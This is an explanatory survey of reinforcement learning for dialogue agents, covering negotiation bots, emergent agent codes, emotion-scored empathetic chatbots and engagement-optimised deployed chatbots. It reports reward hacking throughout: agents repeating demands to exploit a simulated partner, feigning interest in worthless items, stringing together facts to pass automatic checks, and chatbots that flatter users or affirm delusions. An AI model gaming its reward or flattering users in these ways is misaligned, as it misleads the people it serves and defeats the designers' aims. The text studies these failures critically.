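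## Negotiation rewarded by points won

Bargaining over goods is easier to score than casual chat because each side can add up the value of what it gets. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used that total as the reward for agents that negotiated in English. Reinforcement learning greatly raised the agents' scores against a simulated partner. The agents also got better deals from people, but so many of those negotiations ended without agreement that their average score did not rise.

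### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player's values for the items are private and add up to 10 points. In one negotiation over a book, a hat and three balls, the agent valued the book at 6 points, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. Its human partner valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If the agent took the book and the hat, it would score 10 and the partner would score 6. Lewis and colleagues chose the values so that every item was worth something to at least one player and the two could never both score 10.

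The players exchange messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters who gets which items, and if the entries conflict, both score 0. They can also give up after ten turns, again for 0 points.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk held 5,808 of these negotiations with each other. They reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. Lewis and colleagues used the records to train a supervised model, which received one player's values and learned to predict the words of both players and the final division. The model wrote fluent messages but settled too readily.

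### Practice against a fixed partner

For RL, one copy of the supervised model learned while another played the partner and stayed unchanged. The method was REINFORCE. After each conversation, every word that the learner had written received the credit

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the learner's score, μ is the running average of its scores, t is the word's position and T is the length of the conversation. With γ = 0.95, words near the end count for more. If the learner scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72. The learner practised in 4,086 conversations.

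### Simulating the conversation before speaking

Lewis and colleagues also changed how the agent picks a message, without changing the model. Because the model predicts the words of both players, it can simulate the rest of a conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages, runs five simulations for each, and sends the message with the highest average score. Each simulation is called a *rollout*. The agent multiplies each score by the estimated probability of that division, because the players score nothing if their entries conflict.

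Suppose the partner offers a deal worth 5 points, so accepting earns 5 points in every rollout. A counter-offer earns 8 points in four of five rollouts and nothing in the other, where no deal is reached. The counter-offer averages 6.4 points, so the agent makes it. A model that only imitates people would lean towards accepting. There are few ways to say yes and many ways to word a counter-offer, so any single acceptance tends to be more likely than any single counter-offer.

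### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues first tested the agents against the supervised model, the same partner they had practised with:

| Agent | Agent's score | Partner's score | Deals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| RL and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% |

They then had the agents negotiate with people on Mechanical Turk, who believed that they were dealing with other people:

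| Agent | Points per agreed deal | Deals agreed | Agent's overall score | Partner's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.2 | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| RL | 6.4 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 7.1 | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| RL and rollouts | 8.0 | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The overall score counts a failed negotiation as 0, so it is roughly the points per agreed deal times the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

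- RL and rollouts: 8.0 × 0.572 ≈ 4.6
- Supervised: 6.2 × 0.765 ≈ 4.7

Lewis and colleagues' claim that their RL agents outperformed the supervised one in negotiations with people holds only for the deals that went through. Across all negotiations, both RL agents scored slightly lower than the supervised agent, though a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. The only agent that scored higher than the supervised one used rollouts without any RL.

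The average over agreed deals is misleading because an agent can raise it by refusing low-scoring deals. Suppose half of an agent's partners offer it deals worth 8 points and the other half offer deals worth 4. If it accepts every deal, it averages 6. If it turns down the 4-point deals, its average per agreed deal rises to 8, but its overall average falls to 4.

Lewis and colleagues also point out that the agent with RL and rollouts scored more than its human partners, and Facebook announced in June 2017 that the agent had matched the performance of human negotiators. But the agent came out ahead because its partners scored only 4.2, compared with 5.8 against the supervised agent, while its own score stayed about the same. People negotiating with each other averaged 6.0, well above the agent's 4.6. Even if that 6.0 leaves out failed negotiations, the overall average would be about 4.8 (6.0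 × 0.801, the share that ended in agreement), which is still higher than the agent's.

The tougher agent did better on one measure, the share of deals that were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. This was true of 82.4% of the deals people made with the RL-and-rollouts agent and 66.2% of those they made with the supervised one. In the negotiation over the book, the hat and the three balls, the human at first demanded only the book, which was worth 3 points to them. The agent held out for the book and the hat and got them, and the human took the balls, worth 6.

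### What the simulated partner allowed

The reward counted a failed negotiation as 0, so it did not encourage the agent to lose deals. The problem came from the training partner, a supervised model. Agents trained for points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on that model than on people.

Suppose the partner offers a deal worth 6 points and the agent wants one worth 8. Repeating the demand raises the agent's expected score only if the partner gives in more than 6/8, or 75%, of the time. With RL and rollouts, the agent reached a deal in 94.4% of negotiations with the supervised model but only 57.2% of those with people. These rates don't measure the chance that a partner gives in at a particular moment, but they suggest why stubbornness worked in practice sessions but not with people.

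People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent. The way they were paid may have made this easier. In the original negotiations, workers earned 15 cents for each conversation and another 5 cents for a maximum score. If the same terms applied in the tests, a worker who could no longer get the maximum score lost no money by walking away.

The agent with RL and rollouts also often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the recorded conversations, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the other player rarely bargains further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore learned to associate these words with acceptance. A simulated partner trained on the same conversations would tend to confirm this association.

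### Interest in worthless items

Sometimes the agent asked for items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as though making a concession. In one case there were four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats had value to the agent, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its partner refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The partner accepted, so the agent scored 10 points and the partner 6.

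This behaviour follows from the reward, which depends only on the final division and does not penalise misleading messages. The rules also made the tactic useful, because any item worthless to one player had some value to the other. Rollouts could favour such a message even if the model gave it a low probability, as long as it was among the ten drafts.

Lewis and colleagues offer limited evidence for their conclusion that their agents learned to deceive without being designed to. In the example, the agent never claimed to value the books, and asking for a lot before settling for less is ordinary haggling. Facebook's announcement describes feigned interest as a tactic that people use regularly, so the model could have learned it by imitation. Lewis and colleagues say that people in the records were generally honest, but they don't compare how often the supervised and reward-trained agents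 feigned interest, so it is unclear how much training for points added to the behavior.

### Why agents drift from English

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the agents' language diverged from human language when both were learning. The score depends only on who gets the items, so it doesn't favor English. If one agent repeats a word three times to claim three balls, and the other learns to read it that way, they earn the same points as they would with a proper sentence. A fixed partner can't learn a new code, so the learner has to keep writing messages that a model of English responds to.

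As a second safeguard, they made one supervised update on human conversations after every four RL updates. With both safeguards, the model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Later researchers have often used a KL penalty for the same purpose.

Some early experiments rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, and after thousands of conversations the agents used English words in ways that people wouldn't. The researchers wanted agents that could talk to people, so they stopped those experiments and changed the training. Facebook mentioned the drift and the remedy in its own announcement in June 2017. A month later, newspapers described the drift as machines getting out of control. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language. Mike Lewis, the lead researcher, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project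 hasn't been shut down."

The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) also rejected the scare story, but it attributed the strange text to a software bug. The programs had in fact done what they were rewarded for. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates one message from these conversations, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

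### Codes for familiar objects

Agents can earn full reward with an invented code that is a poor language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested this with agents that started with no English. One agent sees one of 64 objects, which vary by four colours, four styles and four shapes. The other must find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each question and answer is a single symbol with no preset meaning. Both agents receive 1 if the final guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

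Kottur and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier turns | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

Two answers, each chosen from 64 symbols, can form 64², or 4,096, codes. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code. New objects had no agreed code, so the agents usually failed on them.

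Twelve answer symbols were enough to name every colour, style and shape, but the agents still didn't use one for each. The questioner used its first question to indicate which two attributes it wanted, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values, though neither answer meant anything by itself.

In the last version, the answerer couldn't tell the first question from the second, so each symbol needed a stable meaning. When the question was about colour, for example, answer 1 always meant blue. The agents could then describe most objects they had never seen. The test had only about 13 objects, so the large difference between the versions is more informative than the exact percentages. The reward was the same in all three versions, and the agents developed reusable words only when the limits on symbols and memory ruled out the alternatives.

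### Training a plan instead of the words

Alternating RL with supervised training keeps an agent's words closer to human ones, but the two kinds of update can conflict. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, separated the decision about what to say from the wording. One network reads the conversation and chooses a hidden plan, and another turns the plan into a message. For negotiation, the plan consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, plans. The networks learn to use the symbols during supervised training on human conversations, without anyone assigning them meanings.

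RL then adjusts only the network that chooses the plan. The agent makes one decision per message instead of one per word, which makes it easier to tell which decisions led to the reward. The network that writes the words does not change, so RL can't turn its wording into a new code that earns points.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with ordinary word-by-word RL on the game from *Deal or No Deal?*. The word-by-word agent received one supervised update for every four RL updates, as in the original work, while the agent with a plan received none:

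| Agent | Perplexity on human messages | Score | Deals agreed | Distinct messages in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before RL | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word by word, after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Hidden plan, before RL | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Hidden plan, after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-by-word agent won slightly more points, but it used only five different messages in all the test negotiations. It had learned that the simulated partner would eventually give in to repeated demands for the hat and the ball. In one negotiation it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times and got both. The sentence is good English, so supervised updates that encourage human wording are a weak defence against this kind of exploit.

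The agent with a plan asked about preferences, proposed different divisions and insisted on important items. Zhao and colleagues take its greater variety as a sign that it had found real strategies. But they tested both agents only against a simulated partner, and the results of Lewis and colleagues give reason to doubt that the agreement rate would stay at 87% with people.

Zhao and colleagues also trained agents on the recorded conversations in MultiWOZ, with the Success rate as the reward. Word-by-word RL without supervised updates raised Success from 61.0% to 79.1%, but BLEU fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The agent had learned to string together train numbers, places and days, which was enough to pass the automatic check for requested information. The problem would have been visible in the usual combined score, which fell from about 85.0 to 81.2. With a hidden plan, Success rose from 57.4% to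 79.2% and BLEU fell less, from 19.1 to 12.8.

### Language models that bargain

By 2026, researchers were training large language models to negotiate over prices and contracts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a seller played by the same kind of model. The buyer knows its budget B, and the seller knows its cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

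R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 15/20 = 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. If the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away.

A program intercepted any seller reply with a price below the seller's cost. Without this check, the buyer could have learned to provoke the seller into mistakes instead of learning to bargain.

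At first the buyer opened with offers close to its budget, but over the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower. In rounds 12 to 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. Its reward then rose again, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better-judged concessions and more persuasive arguments. The 2017 RL agent, by contrast, had little experience of driving a partner away before it negotiated with people, because its simulated partner had agreed to a deal about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that their trained buyer captured more of the available savings than models over ten times its size, and also did well against stronger sellers it had not practised with.

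RL can also push an agent the other way, towards more deals on worse terms. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), RL restored the rate of agreement but reduced the agent's gains, according to Tabacof and Joglekar's *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026). The balance depends partly on the reward for failing to agree. Tabacof and Joglekar, who work at the customer-service software company Intercom, trained language models as sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A deal earned a reward between 0 and 1, depending on its value to the seller, and no deal earned −0.3, so even the worst possible contract was better than none.

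Scoring the 2017 tests with people this way gives the agent with RL and rollouts 0.8 × 0.572 − 0.3 × 0.428, or about 0.33, compared with 0.40 for the supervised agent. The penalty would have made the harm from lost deals much clearer, but it would have had little effect in training because the simulated partner so rarely refused.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained models of four sizes with two buyers from OpenAI's GPT family, then tested them with two different buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. RL raised the average score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Small models can learn more than these figures show, since tripling the learning rate raised the second-smallest model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089.

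A learning rate ten times the original raised the smallest model's average score by 0.050, but most of the gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same model family as the training buyers. The model scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other versions of the smallest model was at most 0.079. Its writing also got worse. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 91.6% included fragments of the computer-readable offer, which it was supposed to keep separate. Tabacof and Joglekar tested only one buyer from each family, so they can't tell whether the gap comes from the shared family or from something particular to GPT-5.6-Terra.

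## Chat rewarded by signs of a user's enjoyment

People rarely stop to grade a casual chat, so a designer who wants the reward to come from users may have to infer it from what they type. Someone who laughs, writes long messages or sounds cheerful is probably enjoying the conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on such signs in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots trained with supervised learning online, collected 14,232 exchanges over several months and used these recordings for RL. The new chatbots drew more signs of enjoyment from users than the original model did, but users did not rate their conversation any higher.

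### Seven signals in a recorded chat

A program computed the reward from seven measurements with similar weights:

| Signal | What the program measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's question | 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | How often "ha" appeared in the user's response | 0.153 |
| Words typed | Number of words in the user's response | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the user's response was | 0.142 |
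| Change in sentiment | Whether the user's happiest moment came after the unhappiest | 0.142 |
| Similarity | How close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.120 |

Jaques and colleagues scored sentiment with a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a text, giving happy emojis positive weights and unhappy ones negative weights. They rewarded length by giving turn n of a conversation with N turns a reward of γ^(N − n) × N. With γ = 0.5, turn 9 of a ten-turn conversation gets 0.5 × 10 = 5, while turn 5 gets about 0.3.

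Most of these signals depend on how the user responds. But a bot can earn the question reward on its own, and it can raise similarity by paraphrasing what the user just typed.

Jaques and colleagues did not let the bots learn during live conversations, because users might teach them to be abusive and nobody could check a new policy before users talked to it. Instead, the bots learned from a fixed set of recorded chats, an approach called *offline RL*, or batch RL. This also let the researchers devise new rewards later and compute them from the same chats.

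### Overrated words

Q-learning can in principle learn from anyone's recorded conversations. Here an action is the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the network has to estimate a value for each word.

The trouble comes from the Q-learning update, which uses the highest estimate among the possible next actions. Suppose two possible next words are both really worth 0.5, and each estimate is off by 0.3, as often too high as too low. The higher estimate is 0.8 unless both happen to be too low, so on average it is

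0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

With ten such words, the highest estimate is 0.8 about 99.9% of the time. The more words there are to choose from, the more likely the top-ranked word is first only because its estimate is too high.

A system that talks to users while it learns will try the overrated word, get a worse response than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline system can't do this, because the recording shows only what happened after the word the bot actually used, not what would have happened after any of the other 19,999. The inflated estimate then enters the target for the previous word, so the error spreads back through the reply.

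Jaques and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to estimate each future value five times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and keep the lowest result. This lowers the values of unfamiliar words most, because their estimates vary more. If the estimates range from 0.48 to 0.52 for a familiar word and from 0.1 to 0.9 for an unfamiliar one, the system uses 0.48 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

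### The KL penalty

The other remedy was to keep the new policy close to the original supervised model, which had learned ordinary English from far more text than the recorded chats. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the trained policy's probabilities q are from the original model's probabilities p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero if the two are identical, and large if q favours something that p makes very unlikely. Jaques and colleagues maximized

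L = E[r] / c − KL(q‖p)

where E[r] is the expected reward under q. A larger c makes the reward count for less and the original model for more.

The best q has a simple form. Writing L as a single sum over the possible texts gives

L = Σ q(x) [r(x)/c + log p(x) − log q(x)] = Σ q(x) log [p(x) exp(r(x)/c) / q(x)].

The quantities p(x) exp(r(x)/c) don't usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

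q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/c) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives L = log Z − KL(q‖q*). Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so L is highest when q equals q*. The best policy is therefore the original model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/c) and then rescaled.

Suppose an odd phrase has an original probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while a normal phrase has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2. Before rescaling, they get:

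| Phrase | p | r | p × exp(r/c) at c = 0.1 | p × exp(r/c) at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.001 | 1 | 22.0 | 0.0074 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.75 |

The odd phrase is about six times as likely as the normal one at c = 0.1, but the normal phrase is about 100 times as likely at c = 0.5. The two are equally likely at about c = 0.13. If c is too low, the model favors the odd phrase despite the penalty, and if c is very high, training gives back the original model. Jaques and colleagues set c to 2, but the strength of the penalty at that value depends on how large the rewards are.

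In training, Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to each word by adding log p − log q to its reward. The log p part is −6.9 for a word with an original probability of 0.001 and −0.7 for one with a probability of 0.5. The − log q part favours variety, because it is larger for words that the policy rarely uses. One version of the method, Ψ-learning (psi-learning), also replaced the highest next estimate with a smooth combination of all the estimates, which they expected to reduce overrating further. RLHF systems commonly use the same kind of penalty.

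### A question at every turn

Without the penalty, Q-learning produced a bot that asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions explains why it asked so many. None of the seven signals directly rewards a long reply by the bot, so the length may come from Q-learning overestimating the value of some words.

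The bots trained with the penalty wrote mostly plausible sentences and became very cheerful. When a user typed "hey, what's up?", one of them replied that it was very happy the user was not alone. Jaques and colleagues think polite and cheerful remarks drew positive responses in the recordings.

Ninety people recruited on Mechanical Turk then chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. Plain offline Q-learning scored 11.91, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 14.67. Taking the lowest of five estimates without the penalty did not help (11.07).

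Another rival method sampled words from the original model and picked the one with the highest estimated value. It scored only 10.58. Jaques and colleagues explain that its value estimates had drifted during training, so it chose badly even among ordinary words.

The KL versions did significantly better than the others as a group (p < 0.05), though the 95% intervals for plain Q-learning's total of 11.91 and the total of 14.67 overlap slightly. The true gap may be larger, because the five averages given for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, so 11.91 is probably an error. Even the total of 14.67 is an average of less than 3 out of 7.

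### One signal at a time

Because the recordings were fixed, Jaques and colleagues could also train a separate bot on each signal, and one on the up and down votes that users could give to individual replies:

| Reward | Total rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 13.91 to 16.89 |
| Bot's questions | 14.71 | 13.08 to 16.34 |
| Words typed | 13.70 | 12.26 to 15.14 |
| Change in sentiment | 13.60 | 11.97 to 15.23 |
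| Conversation length | 13.57 | 11.73 to 15.41 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 11.35 to 14.65 |
| Laughter | 12.98 | 11.38 to 14.58 |
| Similarity | 12.43 | 10.68 to 14.18 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that signs of enjoyment are a more practical reward than votes, because users had been told to vote but seldom did. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Every other interval overlaps with the one for sentiment, and the best of eight noisy results will tend to look better than it is.

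Some bots did not elicit the signal they were trained for. The bot trained to make users type more words was not the best at it, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small number of recordings. Laughter was extremely rare, and the bot trained to provoke it became the most supportive and cheerful.

### The original chatbot was better

All these comparisons are between RL bots. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues add that RL bots drew better signals from users than the original supervised model did, but were not rated higher in quality. They suggest that their rewards left out part of what makes a conversation good.

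*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up published a year later, gives the numbers in an appendix. The original model had a total rating of 18.59, almost 4 points above the best combined-reward bot in the same table, and the two intervals don't overlap. "No improvement" therefore understated the result, since the combined-reward bots were rated worse than the original model.

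The follow-up also had a larger experiment of its own. Jaques and colleagues collected 45,179 usable exchanges, after removing profanity and invalid messages, and tested 30 possible signals against users' votes. Conversation length failed this test, because upvoted replies did not score higher on it. They kept eight signals, including the user's sentiment and laughter, the bot's own sentiment, and two measures of how little the bot repeated itself. Eighty new people then rated seven or eight bots each, after talking to each one for at least six turns:

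| Chatbot | Rating in the first experiment | Rating in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original supervised model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Best with combined rewards | 14.67 | 12.18 |
| Plain offline Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Trained on user's sentiment alone | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Trained on users' votes alone | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Trained to avoid repetition alone | Not tested | 15.48 |

Again, the KL penalty clearly beat plain Q-learning, and the original model clearly beat both. Users also gave the original model's replies more favourable votes, although the RL bots drew more of the positive responses that the reward measured. If ratings are the true aim, this is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Checking the signals against votes beforehand did not prevent it. A signal that correlates with good replies in ordinary conversations can stop doing so once a bot is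 trained to increase it.

The original model led by the most in diversity, scoring 4.05 against 2.65. The RL bots repeated themselves more, even though avoiding repetition carried 30% of the reward's weight. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots settled on the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a limited set of recordings.

The bot trained on sentiment also lost its advantage over the one trained on votes, which now had a slightly higher total. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that what to reward remains an open question. They argue that the method is still useful for a designer who needs a polite or positive chatbot and will accept lower ratings from some users.

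### Joy or one more message

Far more recordings became available when Meta released conversations between users and its chatbot BlenderBot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of the bot's messages to train classifiers, each of which predicted one sign of a good reply, such as whether the user would answer. They then had the original BlenderBot model draft 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score, rather than retraining the model with RL.

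Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, and a language model labelled the undesirable replies:

| Predicted sign | Lead over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
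| User shows joy in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The leads for long answers and for joy were significant. Selecting for signs of enjoyment can therefore improve a chatbot on a measure other than those signs, at least when the bot only chooses among its usual replies. But selecting for whether the user answered produced the most controversial replies, and Pang and colleagues suggest this is because users also answer provocations. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies, although a bot that avoids all controversy may also avoid serious subjects that a user wants to discuss.

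### A simulated user's mood

A simulated user, unlike a recorded one, can respond to a new reply. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) describes SAGE, a test in which a language model plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as for sincere praise. After each reply from the chatbot, the model writes down what the person would think and feel, updates a running numerical emotion score and then writes the person's answer.

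Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a reward in *RLVER*. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. If the simulated user starts at 50 and finishes at 80, the reward is 0.8. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the score fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 such situations. On 100 new situations, the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut the share of conversations that ended below 10 from 76% to 9%. The training did little harm to other abilities. For example, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6%.

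DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing by default, so the rise in score from 13.3 to 79.2 shows mainly that the chatbot learned to please that simulated user. In everyday chat, which the training did not cover, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, again with simulated users. Other quality scores also improved, though a language model assigned them. Wang and colleagues checked that higher rewards did not simply come from longer replies, which rules out one kind of reward hacking.

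They also tried a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted 33.1% of the chatbot's approaches instead of 52.4%. Training with this user made the chatbot worse. It scored 66.4 on the ordinary test and 44.7 on a test with the demanding user, where the chatbot trained with the easier user scored 59.6. A weak model has few successes to learn from if almost none of its replies improve the user's mood.

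RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, but "verifiable" is a strong word for this score. A program can check a maths answer against the correct one, but this score is a language model's estimate of how an invented person feels, and people can inspect only the model's written reasons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic conversation "inherently non-verifiable" because no single reply is correct.

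### Ratings from outside the simulator

A later study provides better evidence on whether the conversations improved. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the RLVER training with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and added measures that were not part of the reward. Three people rated conversations from 100 new situations without knowing which model had produced them.

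The researchers also tested two changes to the training. Both used 24 kinds of simulated user, who differed in how readily they confided, how upset they were and how much they trusted the chatbot. One version met these users at random. The other practised more with users whom it satisfied about half the time, using the score

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of successful conversations. The score is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.2 when p is 0.9, so practice moves away from users whom the chatbot almost always satisfies or almost always fails.

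| Measure | Before RL | RLVER | Random users | Adaptive practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's final emotion, 0 to 100 | 53.9 | 72.0 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Human rating, 0 to 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| ESC-Eval, 0 to 4 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| EIBench | −22.4 | −9.8 | −40.6 | −7.6 |
| Overlap with human replies (BLEU-2) | 3.09 | 2.75 | 2.99 | 3.30 |

ESC-Eval and *EIBench* (2026) also use simulated users, but different language models play them. EIBench covers more than comforting users. In one case, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop allows refunds only within 14 days, and the chatbot has to calm the customer without breaking the policy.

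Most importantly, human ratings rose with RLVER, whereas they had fallen with the rewards that Jaques and colleagues used. This may be because Wei and colleagues started from a far more capable model, or because their model could try new replies during training instead of relying on recorded conversations. However, the raters read conversations with simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person in distress would have felt better.

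The other measures are less consistent. ESC-Eval rose by only 0.1 with RLVER, and overlap with human replies fell. Training with random users raised the simulated user's final emotion score by more than 15 points but made the EIBench result much worse than before RL.

### Comfort and agreement

Wei and colleagues describe a simulated user, a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner belittles her work. The chatbot trained with RLVER agrees that he ignored her by choice and joins in insulting him. She becomes angrier and ends the conversation, and her score drops from 40 to 10. The chatbot trained with adaptive practice talks about the effort she put into her work and asks her to think about what she wants, and her score rises to 98.

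In this case the simulator discouraged agreement by lowering the reward for it. But people often feel better when somebody takes their side, and a reward based on mood doesn't separately measure whether the user is right. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It cites conversations in which the assistant kept confirming delusions that frightened users instead of suggesting ordinary explanations.

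A language model can instead score replies against written criteria, which can cover good advice as well as comfort. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues that these criteria usually stay fixed throughout a conversation, even though a user may need reassurance at first, understanding later and practical guidance at the end.

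## User votes and engagement as rewards in deployed chatbots

Jaques and colleagues found that users seldom voted on a chatbot's replies. A company with millions of users can still collect many votes, and it can also track who keeps chatting and who returns another day. Companies have used these signals to choose among a chatbot's replies and to train it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' votes to a ChatGPT update, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

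### Why companies want users' signals

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Chatbot makers usually pay people to judge replies against written guidelines, but these people's preferences may differ from those of ordinary users. Users' reactions come from the people the chatbot serves, cost almost nothing to collect and cover whatever people use it for. They can also be used without knowing the user's goal, a requirement that was the obstacle for NJFun.

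Han and colleagues at Meta also found that users' reactions give some indication of whether they will keep using a chatbot. They studied new users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, who can mark a reply with a heart. When the share of replies a user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, though it controls for how much people used the chatbot on the first day.

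### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from records of whether the app's users kept chatting after a reply and whether they pressed a button to get a different one. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it bland.

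Like BlenderBot in the experiment by Pang and colleagues, the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of several drafts, in this case four. This method is not RL, because the chatbot's parameters never change. It also limits the effect of a bad reward. A reply that the chatbot would write once in 1,000 attempts can reach users at most about four times in 1,000, however high its score, whereas RL could make it the usual reply. But the designer faces the same question about the reward as in RL, because the score still determines which replies people receive. Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards RL.

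They tested it with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product. In one test, groups of new users had either the plain chatbot or one of three reward models for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
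| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

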